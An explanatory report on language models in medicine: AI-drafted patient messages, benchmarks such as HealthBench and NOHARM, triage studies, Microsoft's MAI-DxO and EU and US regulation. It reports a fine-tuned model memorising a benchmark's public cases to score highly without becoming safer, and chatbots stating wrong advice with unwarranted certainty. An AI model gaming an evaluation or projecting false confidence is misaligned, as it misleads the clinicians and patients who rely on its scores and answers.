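The most direct way to test whether clinicians catch mistakes is to plant some in realistic drafts and count how many they send. Studies of the large deployments instead measured use, time and opinions. In one deployment that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used between 17.5% and 35.8% of the drafts, but only 2.6% with little or no editing. They evidently read and changed most of what they sent, but this doesn't show that they changed the right things. The Boston experiment suggests that an editor can improve a draft's wording while leaving its judgement unchanged.

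Better drafts could lead clinicians to check them less carefully. Chen and colleagues warn of this loss of vigilance as clinicians come to trust the models. As an invented example, suppose 7 drafts in 100 contain a dangerous mistake and clinicians miss one in ten of these. Then 7 of every 1,000 drafts reach patients with a dangerous mistake. If a better model makes such mistakes in only 1 draft in 100, but clinicians have grown used to good drafts and now miss seven in ten, the number reaching patients is still 7 in every 1,000.

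The time spent on careful checking also limits how much time a draft can save. Errors and unnecessary details add to doctors' editing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports on a study in which edits to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. Giving the model access to the appointment calendar might therefore save more time than improving its medical knowledge.

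Software can provide a second check. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes a program that checks drafts for a defined list of errors, using material retrieved from the hospital's own records as context. This context greatly reduced how many errors the program flagged, particularly in a category that had produced many false alarms. Clinicians who see too many false alarms will stop reading the warnings. The added context also led the program to flag slightly more drafts as too short or lacking in empathy, perhaps because of how the local clinicians write.

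### Should patients know that a machine wrote the draft?

Patients tend to like AI-written replies but are slightly less satisfied when they know AI wrote them. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) showed 1,455 people replies to three imaginary messages about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which doctors lightly corrected. The researchers varied the stated author independently of the real one, so some people read a doctor's reply labeled as written by AI.

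Members of a hospital's patient advisory committee rated their satisfaction with the replies on a five-point scale, and they scored the AI's text 0.30 points higher than the doctors'. Telling them that a computer had written the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a doctor, and by 0.09 compared with not saying who wrote it. The seriousness of the message made no clear difference to this effect. The participants were not waiting for news about their own health, so real patients might react more strongly.

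Some ethicists argue that respect for patients' autonomy requires hospitals to tell them when AI has drafted a reply, even if this lowers satisfaction. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby doubts that a bare notice would mean much to patients and thinks a full explanation might overwhelm them. Cavalier and colleagues lean towards disclosure, since hiding the source would add to the power clinicians already have over patients. The small drop in satisfaction is a weak reason not to tell them. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to quality, because in another study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, it did not necessarily match clinicians' ratings of the information.

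The wording of the notice also matters. When respondents ranked five possible notices, 33% put first the one stating that "Dr. T." had written the message "with the support of automated tools". That description is fair if the doctor has rewritten a draft, but it misleads the patient about who has thought about their question if the doctor only glanced at the draft before sending it.

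## How reliable are language models in health consultations?

Language models usually give good health advice when a test provides a complete description of the case. They are less reliable when they have to notice that something is missing, judge how urgent a problem is, or help someone who doesn't know which details matter. All of these difficulties arise when people use a chatbot at home, and no clinician reads the answer first, as one would with a drafted reply.

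### Five parts of reliability

A reliable consultation depends on several things, and a model can do well at only some of them. The table shows how each could go wrong for the patient who forgot her tablet.

| Part of reliability | Example of a failure | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct content | The reply gives the wrong rule for her medicine | Exams, HealthBench |
| No dangerous omission | It never asks which medicine she takes | NOHARM, HealthBench |
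| Consistency | It gives different advice if she words the message differently | Reworded cases, repeated questions |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | It states a guess as if it were certain | Caveats, refusals, stated probabilities |
| Right advice on urgency | It tells her to wait when missing a dose is dangerous | Triage tests |

Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care. Under-triage is advice to wait too long, and over-triage is advice to seek care sooner than necessary. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, as was the case for Lang1's risk estimates. Exam benchmarks such as MedQA measure little besides whether an answer's content is correct.

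### HealthBench: points for each reply

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. Physicians have written a rubric for every conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each. Another language model then decides which criteria the reply meets. An invented rubric for the missed tablet might look like this:

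| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks which medicine she takes | 8 |
| Tells her not to take two tablets before checking | 7 |
| Explains which symptoms need urgent help | 5 |
| Gives a missed-dose rule without knowing the medicine | −6 |
| Tells her to take two tablets | −10 |

The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria that the reply meets, divided by the positive points available, here 20.

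- "Please don't double up yet. Which tablet is it?" earns 8 + 7 = 15 points, or 75%.
- "Don't take two. Have your next one at the usual time." earns 7 and loses 6, which leaves 1 point, or 5%.
- "Yes, take two tomorrow." loses 16 points and scores −80%.

The treatment of negative scores makes a large difference to a model's result. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows what it describes as the official method, which averages the scores of all conversations and then raises the average to 0 if it is negative. A model that wrote the best and worst of these replies would average −2.5% and so score 0. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead describes raising each negative score to 0 before averaging. The same two replies would then average 37.5%, and a dangerous reply would lower the average no more than a useless one.

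A model with a good average score can also give occasional bad replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the best models of 2025 scored about a third lower in the worst case than on average, and that they were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

The rubrics have faults too. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examined a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, and flagged 29.6% of its criteria for combining several requirements. Suppose one criterion gave 10 points for asking about the medicine *and* warning against a double dose. A reply that did only one of these would get nothing, but it would get 5 points if the criterion were split into two worth 5 points each. If the original criterion said *or* instead of *and*, the same reply would get all 10 points, and the split would lower its score to 5. When the researchers split such criteria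 and marked the same replies again, scores on the affected conversations moved by up to 15.9 percentage points. The ranking of the six models they tested didn't change, so HealthBench Professional seems better at ranking models than at measuring how good each one is.

### NOHARM: what the advice leaves out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark around possible harm to patients. They started with questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent electronically to specialists, altered the details so that nobody could identify the patients, and kept 100 cases from ten specialties.

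For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. Good advice should include any action rated 7 or more, so leaving one out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as potentially severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

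In mid-2026, Wu and colleagues reported results for 20 language models and four medical tools that search clinical sources before they answer. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The medical tools had the lowest error rates.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the next infusion more slowly and with protective drugs.

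The percentages are not estimates of how many patients would come to harm. Doctors had found these cases difficult enough to ask a specialist, and the language model that marked the answers was strict, often counting an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any of the models. For a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, imperfect advice could still be an improvement.

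Omissions are nevertheless hard for a doctor to notice, as in drafted replies that fail to tell a patient to come in.

NOHARM also tests consistency. Each case has ten variants with changes that specialists judged irrelevant to the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the variants, but performance dropped less for the medical search tools than for the general models.

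### Asking the same question twice

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems in July 2026. They repeated each question in a new conversation about ten days later. Respiratory physicians marked the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

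| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Answers with a major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Clinically consistent answers | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The first three rows cover the first round of answers. A third of the questions described emergencies, probably a far larger share than chatbots normally receive, so the overall error rates would be lower for everyday questions. There were only 50 emergencies, so 8% is four questions. Some of the inconsistency may come from changes the companies made to their chatbots between the two rounds, which the researchers couldn't see. The cause makes little difference to patients, who get one answer and cannot tell whether the chatbot would have answered differently last week.

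### Confident answers to leading questions

A study in the journal *BMJ Open* found much less favourable results. Researchers judged 20% of chatbots' answers highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They considered an answer problematic if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm.

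The study came out in April 2026, but the researchers tested the chatbots in February 2025. They asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They chose these subjects because misinformation about them is common, and worded the questions to elicit it. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced about 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. Because the models were old and the questions adversarial, the one-in-five rate of highly problematic answers probably overstates the risk of an ordinary question today.

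The study's finding about confidence may have dated less. The chatbots nearly always sounded certain, added few caveats, and declined to answer only two of the 250 questions. If good and bad answers sound equally certain, a patient can't use the tone to decide which ones to check. But tone is only a rough guide to a model's confidence. To measure whether confidence matches accuracy, researchers would need a probability for each answer, and the probability a model gives depends partly on how they ask for it.

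### Advice on urgency

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) and reported that it recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies. They wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. The tool had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

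The 52% is 33 of 64 answers, which came from only four cases covering two conditions. These were a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In an additional test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the main artery, none of the tool's 128 answers under-triaged the patient. The tool apparently recognised textbook emergencies but underestimated illnesses that were still getting worse. In the asthma case, it identified an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough but concluded that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure.

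The tool also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, mostly a routine appointment. In borderline cases, it was more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative offered reassurance.

Its response to suicidal thoughts was inconsistent. When a patient mentioned thinking about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 answers, but it appeared in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case.

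In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) checked how much of the 52% came from the format of the test. They used six general models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, and gave each model the basic version of all 60 cases. The table shows the results for the same four emergencies.

| Format | Answers scored as under-triage |
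|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer in ordinary prose | 50% |
| Patient-style message, answer by letter | 21% |

The 50% figure is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those answers recommended same-day care, which the scale counts as less urgent than going to the emergency department now. Also, 60% of the prose answers made the advice depend on something the patient should check or report. A doctor on the telephone would do the same, but a test with a single message can't measure what happens after the patient replies.

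In a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in prose. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, so their results give no reason to doubt the finding about it.

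Rule-based triage also makes mistakes. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the UK's NHS 111 online symptom checker. Both chatbots recommended hospital care for all five emergency cases. The symptom checker missed one, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness, and offered a call with a nurse. But the chatbots overestimated the urgency of a kidney infection, while the symptom checker classified every non-emergency correctly. Five emergencies are too few to establish which approach is safer.

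### When members of the public use the models

In all of these tests, researchers wrote the case descriptions. A trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when members of the public describe the case themselves. Each of the 1,298 participants read about everyday medical situations from a set of ten, imagined being the patient, and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned some people to one of three language models and let the rest use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

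The main result, cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), is that language models on their own identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The gap was smaller for choosing the right kind of care, which the models alone did in about 56% of cases and people using them did in under 45%. People with a language model did no better on either measure than people without one.

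Participants often left important details out of the conversations, and the models didn't always ask for them. The models offered several possible conditions and participants couldn't tell which to take seriously, so participants named relevant conditions in their final answers much less often than the models had mentioned them. Small differences in wording sometimes changed the advice greatly. Two participants described the same sudden brain bleed in similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

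A doctor avoids some of these problems by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one. Patients don't know in advance which parts of their history will matter, and most tests of language models avoid this problem by supplying the relevant history at the start.

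The Oxford trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Newer models may hold better conversations, but greater medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap, because the older models already identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time and could have improved by only about five percentage points.

Newer studies have tested parts of the same problem without repeating the trial. Wu and colleagues gave 101 US physicians six written NOHARM cases each. The physicians worked on two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 (a 2026 model), and two with anything they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored lower than those of the best models working alone. Physicians who used AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had included all its recommendations, their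 plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's.

Google tried to improve the conversation itself. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study that Google offered to 5,960 US adults through its health app. The study compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that guides people through a series of steps before a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more thorough and better suited to each patient, and about equally safe. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the agents help people make the right decision about care, which the Oxford trial measured.

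### MAI-DxO and difficult diagnoses

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has produced some of the strongest results in favour of AI diagnosis. *Science* published the study in October 2026, and Microsoft announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

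*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version worked. The program or physician first sees a few sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and provides a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the original article didn't mention, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because a missing result would reveal that the test was irrelevant. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

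MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another chooses tests to distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and the last checks for errors.

In the 2025 version, this panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. With OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, it mainly saved money. o3 alone scored 78.6% and ordered care costing $7,850 per case, while the panel scored 79.9% and ordered care costing $2,397. The best 2026 results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, according to a Ukrainian report, Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*.

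The comparison was less fair to doctors than it appears from the scores. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. The simulation also differed from talking to a patient. It tested the choice of questions, which exams don't, but the gatekeeper had every answer and replied in clear medical language, while real patients can forget symptoms or misunderstand questions. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not show any effect on patients. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have begun a study with real patients.

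Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested a reasoning model from OpenAI on the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and at decisions about care. In one case, it correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms. Here too, the model worked from information clinicians had already collected.

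### Penda Health: checking clinicians during visits

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, tested a language model in routine care. In a 2025 study with OpenAI, Robert Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult over 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. The tool used GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians had to look at red alerts before continuing.

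Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards, though most people with minor illnesses recover whatever care they receive. OpenAI supplied the model and took part in the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

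The tool's design avoids the main weakness in the Oxford trial because a trained person examines the patient and decides what to write down, and the model looks for anything that person missed. Penda's results are good evidence for using a model as a second check, but little evidence for using one in place of a clinician.

### Training a model to interview patients

In October 2026, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues at Google and several universities reported in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* that training can make a model better at asking questions. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite conduct first interviews with simulated psychiatric patients, used another language model to score each conversation, and updated Gemini with the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

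They then compared the trained model with its base model, giving both the same instructions and tools. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients who revealed important facts only if the model gained their trust and asked the right questions. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted each interview. They preferred the trained model in 46 of 60 pairs. The last row of the table comes from a separate test with 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour.

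| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of messages from the model | 8 | 60 |
| Good communication, as rated by the "patients" | 65.2% | 82.0% |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Acute safety risks under-triaged | 30.5% | 12.9% |

The first row probably explains much of the rest, because the base model stopped after a few questions while the trained one kept going. The trained model's largest gains were in areas such as past medical history and physical symptoms. However, real patients in distress might not stay for 60 messages, and the psychiatrists who talked to the model knew they were testing it.

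The trained model is still far from ready to work alone. It recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 46.7% of the interviews with psychiatrists, and it left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of the simulated interviews. Software that screens a model's messages for harmful text can't catch these omissions, because a question the model never asks doesn't appear in its messages.

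### Did medical fine-tuning make the difference?

Most of the systems in these studies were general models with instructions.

| System | Adaptation for medicine |
|---|---|
| Models in the Oxford trial | None |
| Chatbots in the respiratory test | A two-sentence prompt |
| MAI-DxO | Instructions to play five doctors |
| Penda's AI Consult | Instructions |
| Medical search tools in NOHARM | Retrieval and probably detailed instructions; any fine-tuning is unknown |
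| ChatGPT Health | A health product; any fine-tuning is unknown |
| Psychiatric interviewer | Reinforcement learning |

In the Oxford trial, language models identified relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in under 34.5%. Medical fine-tuning can't explain this difference, the largest one here, because both results came from the same models. It also doesn't explain the results of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, because that system used general models with elaborate prompts.

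Instructions account for part of the medical search tools' lead in NOHARM. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt asking for complete advice, the general models improved and the medical tools got worse, probably because the medical tools' makers had already given them suitable instructions. The medical tools still led with every prompt. Their access to clinical sources is a likely reason, but as with OpenEvidence, outsiders can't separate the effect of retrieval from that of any training.

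Wu and colleagues also showed how fine-tuning can produce a misleading score. They used LoRA to train a small MedGemma model on the 30% of NOHARM cases they had made public. The model then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the hidden ones, so it had memorised the answers without becoming a safer adviser. None of the other models they tested showed this pattern.

The psychiatric study provides the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can help, since the two models differed only in their training. However, the base model is one of Google's smaller and cheaper ones. A stronger general model might conduct an equally thorough interview if instructed to keep asking questions, and this comparison can't rule that out.

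## What checks does an adapted model need before it advises patients?

Before relying on an adapted model, a clinic should test the complete system on its own patients' questions, test emergencies separately, and then try it with real users. Testing a few hundred cases can rule out frequent serious errors but not rare ones. Who is legally responsible depends mainly on what the software is for, and in the European Union a clinic can take on a developer's duties even if it hasn't fine-tuned the model.

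### A statement of intended use

Suppose the clinic from the missed-tablet example has adapted a general model to answer questions about medicines. The clinic first writes down what the software is for, who will use it and what it must not do. The statement might say that the software drafts replies to adults who have missed a dose of a medicine on the clinic's list, that a nurse checks every draft, and that the software does not deal with symptoms, overdoses, pregnancy or children.

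The maker's statement of what the model is for determines which cases to test, and it has legal consequences. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*, a guide to the EU's rules on medical software, the same software may or may not count as a medical device, depending on its stated purpose.

However, a carefully worded statement of purpose doesn't settle whether a model is regulated. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that, under the draft guidelines, the intended purpose includes any use the maker could reasonably foresee, unless the maker excludes it in the documentation, advertising and terms of service. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) similarly argues that, under US law, marketing ChatGPT Health as something other than a diagnostic tool is not enough for OpenAI to escape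 regulation. The clinic's narrow statement won't help much if its website invites patients to "ask us anything about your health".

### The clinic's own cases

Next, the clinic collects real questions that it did not use for training, and a pharmacist lists what a good reply to each must contain. Some questions should lack a vital fact, such as the name of the medicine. The clinic then gives the same questions and leaflets to the adapted model, its base model and a current general model. Comparing the adapted model with its base shows whether the adaptation helped or did damage, and comparing it with the current general model shows whether the clinic needed to adapt anything.

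The most informative cases are those where two models disagree. Suppose that, out of 300 cases, the adapted model alone is right in 20 and its base alone is right in 8. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the adapted model is probably better. The pharmacist should still read the eight new failures, because one of them might tell a patient to double a blood thinner dose.

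The test has to cover the instructions and the search program as well as the model. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly suggests evaluating the final device as configured for real use, not the foundation model, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

### What a clean test proves

If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of getting through n independent cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

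(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. The last column of the table is calculated for a clinic that answers 50 messages a day.

| Cases with no serious error | The true rate could still be | Serious errors at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 5 a day |
| 300 | about 1% | 1 every two days |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 every 20 days |

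A single serious error in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. With one error, the clinic would need about 4,700 cases to show that the rate is below 0.1%. A good model can also fail the test. If its true rate is 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error.

Marking the cases takes the most work. At two minutes each, 3,000 cases take a pharmacist 100 hours. Finding no serious errors in 300 cases puts the upper limit on their rate at 1%, but only if the cases resemble the messages patients really send and the pharmacist notices every serious error. If the pharmacist notices only four in five, the limit rises to 1.25%.

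### Repeated and reworded questions

A model can answer the same question differently each time. If it gives dangerous advice one time in ten, a clinic that runs the question once has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A clinic can rarely run every case that often, so it makes sense to start with the medicines for which a wrong dose does the most harm.

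The clinic should also test consistency by rewording its questions with brand names, spelling mistakes and hopeful phrasing such as "it's fine to take two, isn't it?" The reworded versions do not count as new cases. Ten versions of 30 questions produce 300 answers, but if rewording a question never changes whether the model gets it right, the answers count as only 30 independent cases, and the limit is 10%, not 1%.

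### Urgent messages

Some messages should go to a person immediately, such as one from a transplant patient who has missed several days of anti-rejection medication. If one message in a hundred is urgent, a random sample of 300 contains only about three urgent ones, so catching them all is very weak evidence that the software handles emergencies reliably. The clinic has to collect urgent messages separately. It needs about 100, with none missed, to show that the software misses fewer than 3% of them.

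It should add reassuring details to some of them, such as the normal laboratory results that made ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappear.

False alarms also matter, though the clinic can tolerate many of them. If 10 out of 1,000 messages were urgent, a filter that caught 95% of urgent messages and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would flag about 109. The nurse would read roughly ten non-urgent messages for each urgent one, and the filter would miss one urgent message for every 2,000 messages received, or one every 40 days. The clinic also has to decide what happens to flagged messages at night, when nobody is in the office to read them.

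### Trials with nurses and patients

The Oxford trial of chatbot users showed that a model's good test answers don't guarantee good decisions. The clinic could first have the model draft replies without sending them, and compare them with the nurses' own. It could then let nurses use the drafts, planting mistakes in some to see whether the nurses catch them. Before any reply is sent, someone has to remove any planted mistakes the nurses missed.

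Planting mistakes for the nurses to catch can greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. If the model makes no serious error in 300 cases, its error rate is probably below 1%. If the nurses catch all of 60 planted mistakes, they probably miss fewer than 5%. Multiplying these limits gives a rate of at most 0.05% for dangerous replies reaching patients. This takes 360 cases instead of 6,000, but confidence in the result is lower, about 90%, because both limits have to hold. The planted mistakes also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and nurses who know about the test may be more careful than they will be six months later.

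If patients will get answers directly from the model, the clinic should first ask volunteers to write their own questions, read the replies and say what they would do next. The consultation is unsafe if someone reads "do not double the dose" and still plans to take two tablets.

### When the supplier changes the model

A new version of the model can invalidate all of these results. The clinic should ask its supplier to keep the version fixed and to give notice of any change, and it should rerun its test cases before switching. According to the law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the FDA's discussion paper raises the same issue for manufacturers, who may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. The clinic should also retest after changing its own instructions or leaflets.

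If staff adjust the instructions until the model passes the same 300 test cases, passing no longer predicts how well it will handle new ones. The clinic can avoid this by adding recent questions to each test and keeping some test cases that nobody looks at while adjusting the system.

### Limits on what the model can write

Software can also restrict the model's output. Every restriction makes the system less useful in some way, and there is too little evidence on how much.

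The strictest method is to limit the model to a set of approved responses, as Smart Reply did. A pharmacist would write the missed-dose advice for each medicine, and the model would only choose from it. The model then can't invent a dose, though it can still choose the advice for the wrong drug. It also could not answer questions about any medicine the pharmacist had not yet covered. Smart Reply offered suggestions for only about 11% of messages, although many of the rest needed no reply.

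Requiring a source for each claim allows more varied answers and lets the nurse check them. But answers with citations can still be wrong, as the errors of legal research tools show. Such a system also can't help when its library has nothing relevant. In the 2024 comparison, OpenEvidence answered only about a quarter of the questions well.

The third method is to let the model decline to answer some questions. If it declined 19% of them, as UpToDate's tool did in the NYU study, the clinic's nurses would have to answer nine or ten of the day's 50 messages from scratch. Declining improves safety only if the model declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. If a model makes six serious errors in 300 cases, declining 19% of the cases at random would still leave about five.

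For missed doses, the clinic could combine approved advice for common medicines with a link to the leaflet. If the patient hasn't named her medicine, the software should prompt her for its name, which is more useful than refusing to answer and just as safe.

### When US law treats the software as a medical device

In the United States, software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is generally a medical device. Congress has exempted some software that supports health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January, lists four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

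- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software

The clinic's drafting tool could qualify for the exemption because nurses and pharmacists count as health professionals and the tool shows the nurse the leaflet behind each draft. It would lose the exemption if it also interpreted a patient's photograph of a rash or the readings from a continuous glucose monitor. The conditions are the same whether or not anyone fine-tuned the model.

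If the software answers patients directly, this exemption can't apply. Even so, not every health chatbot needs the FDA's permission, because the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some functions it considers low-risk. But telling individual patients how to take their medicines would be hard to describe as general wellness advice. One company, UpDoc, received FDA clearance in December 2025 for what it calls the first such device to use patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

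The rules may change. In its August discussion paper, the FDA proposed assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the paper is not binding. Law360 reports that courts have not yet dealt extensively with when a chatbot is a medical device.

### Who is the provider under the EU AI Act?

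The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider of a general model from the provider of a system built on it. Fine-tuning a model rarely makes someone its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original, and the new provider then has to document only its own changes. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the original figure is unknown and can't be estimated, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models.

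The clinic's training would fall far below both thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so three passes through 5,000 emails of 300 tokens each, with a model of 8 billion parameters, would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is about 1/150,000 of the lower threshold.

A clinic that adapts a general-purpose model can become the provider of the resulting system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, gives that role to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. Writing a system prompt that turns a general chatbot into a medication adviser could be enough. The original supplier must then share technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so the clinic should read the supplier's terms before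 it starts.

Health use does not automatically count as high-risk. There are two main ways for it to qualify:

| Route | What it covers | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | AI that is a device, or a safety component of one, and needs approval from an independent assessor | 2 August 2028 |
| Listed uses | Includes triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |

The dates come from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which describes the July amendments that postponed them. The lawyer Nils Lölfing told Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, that the first route covers roughly Class IIa devices and above. According to OpenRegulatory's guide, software that provides information for treatment decisions is at least Class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Software that advises on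 a particular patient's doses would therefore probably be high-risk, while an appointment scheduler would not. EU medical device law already applies, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect.

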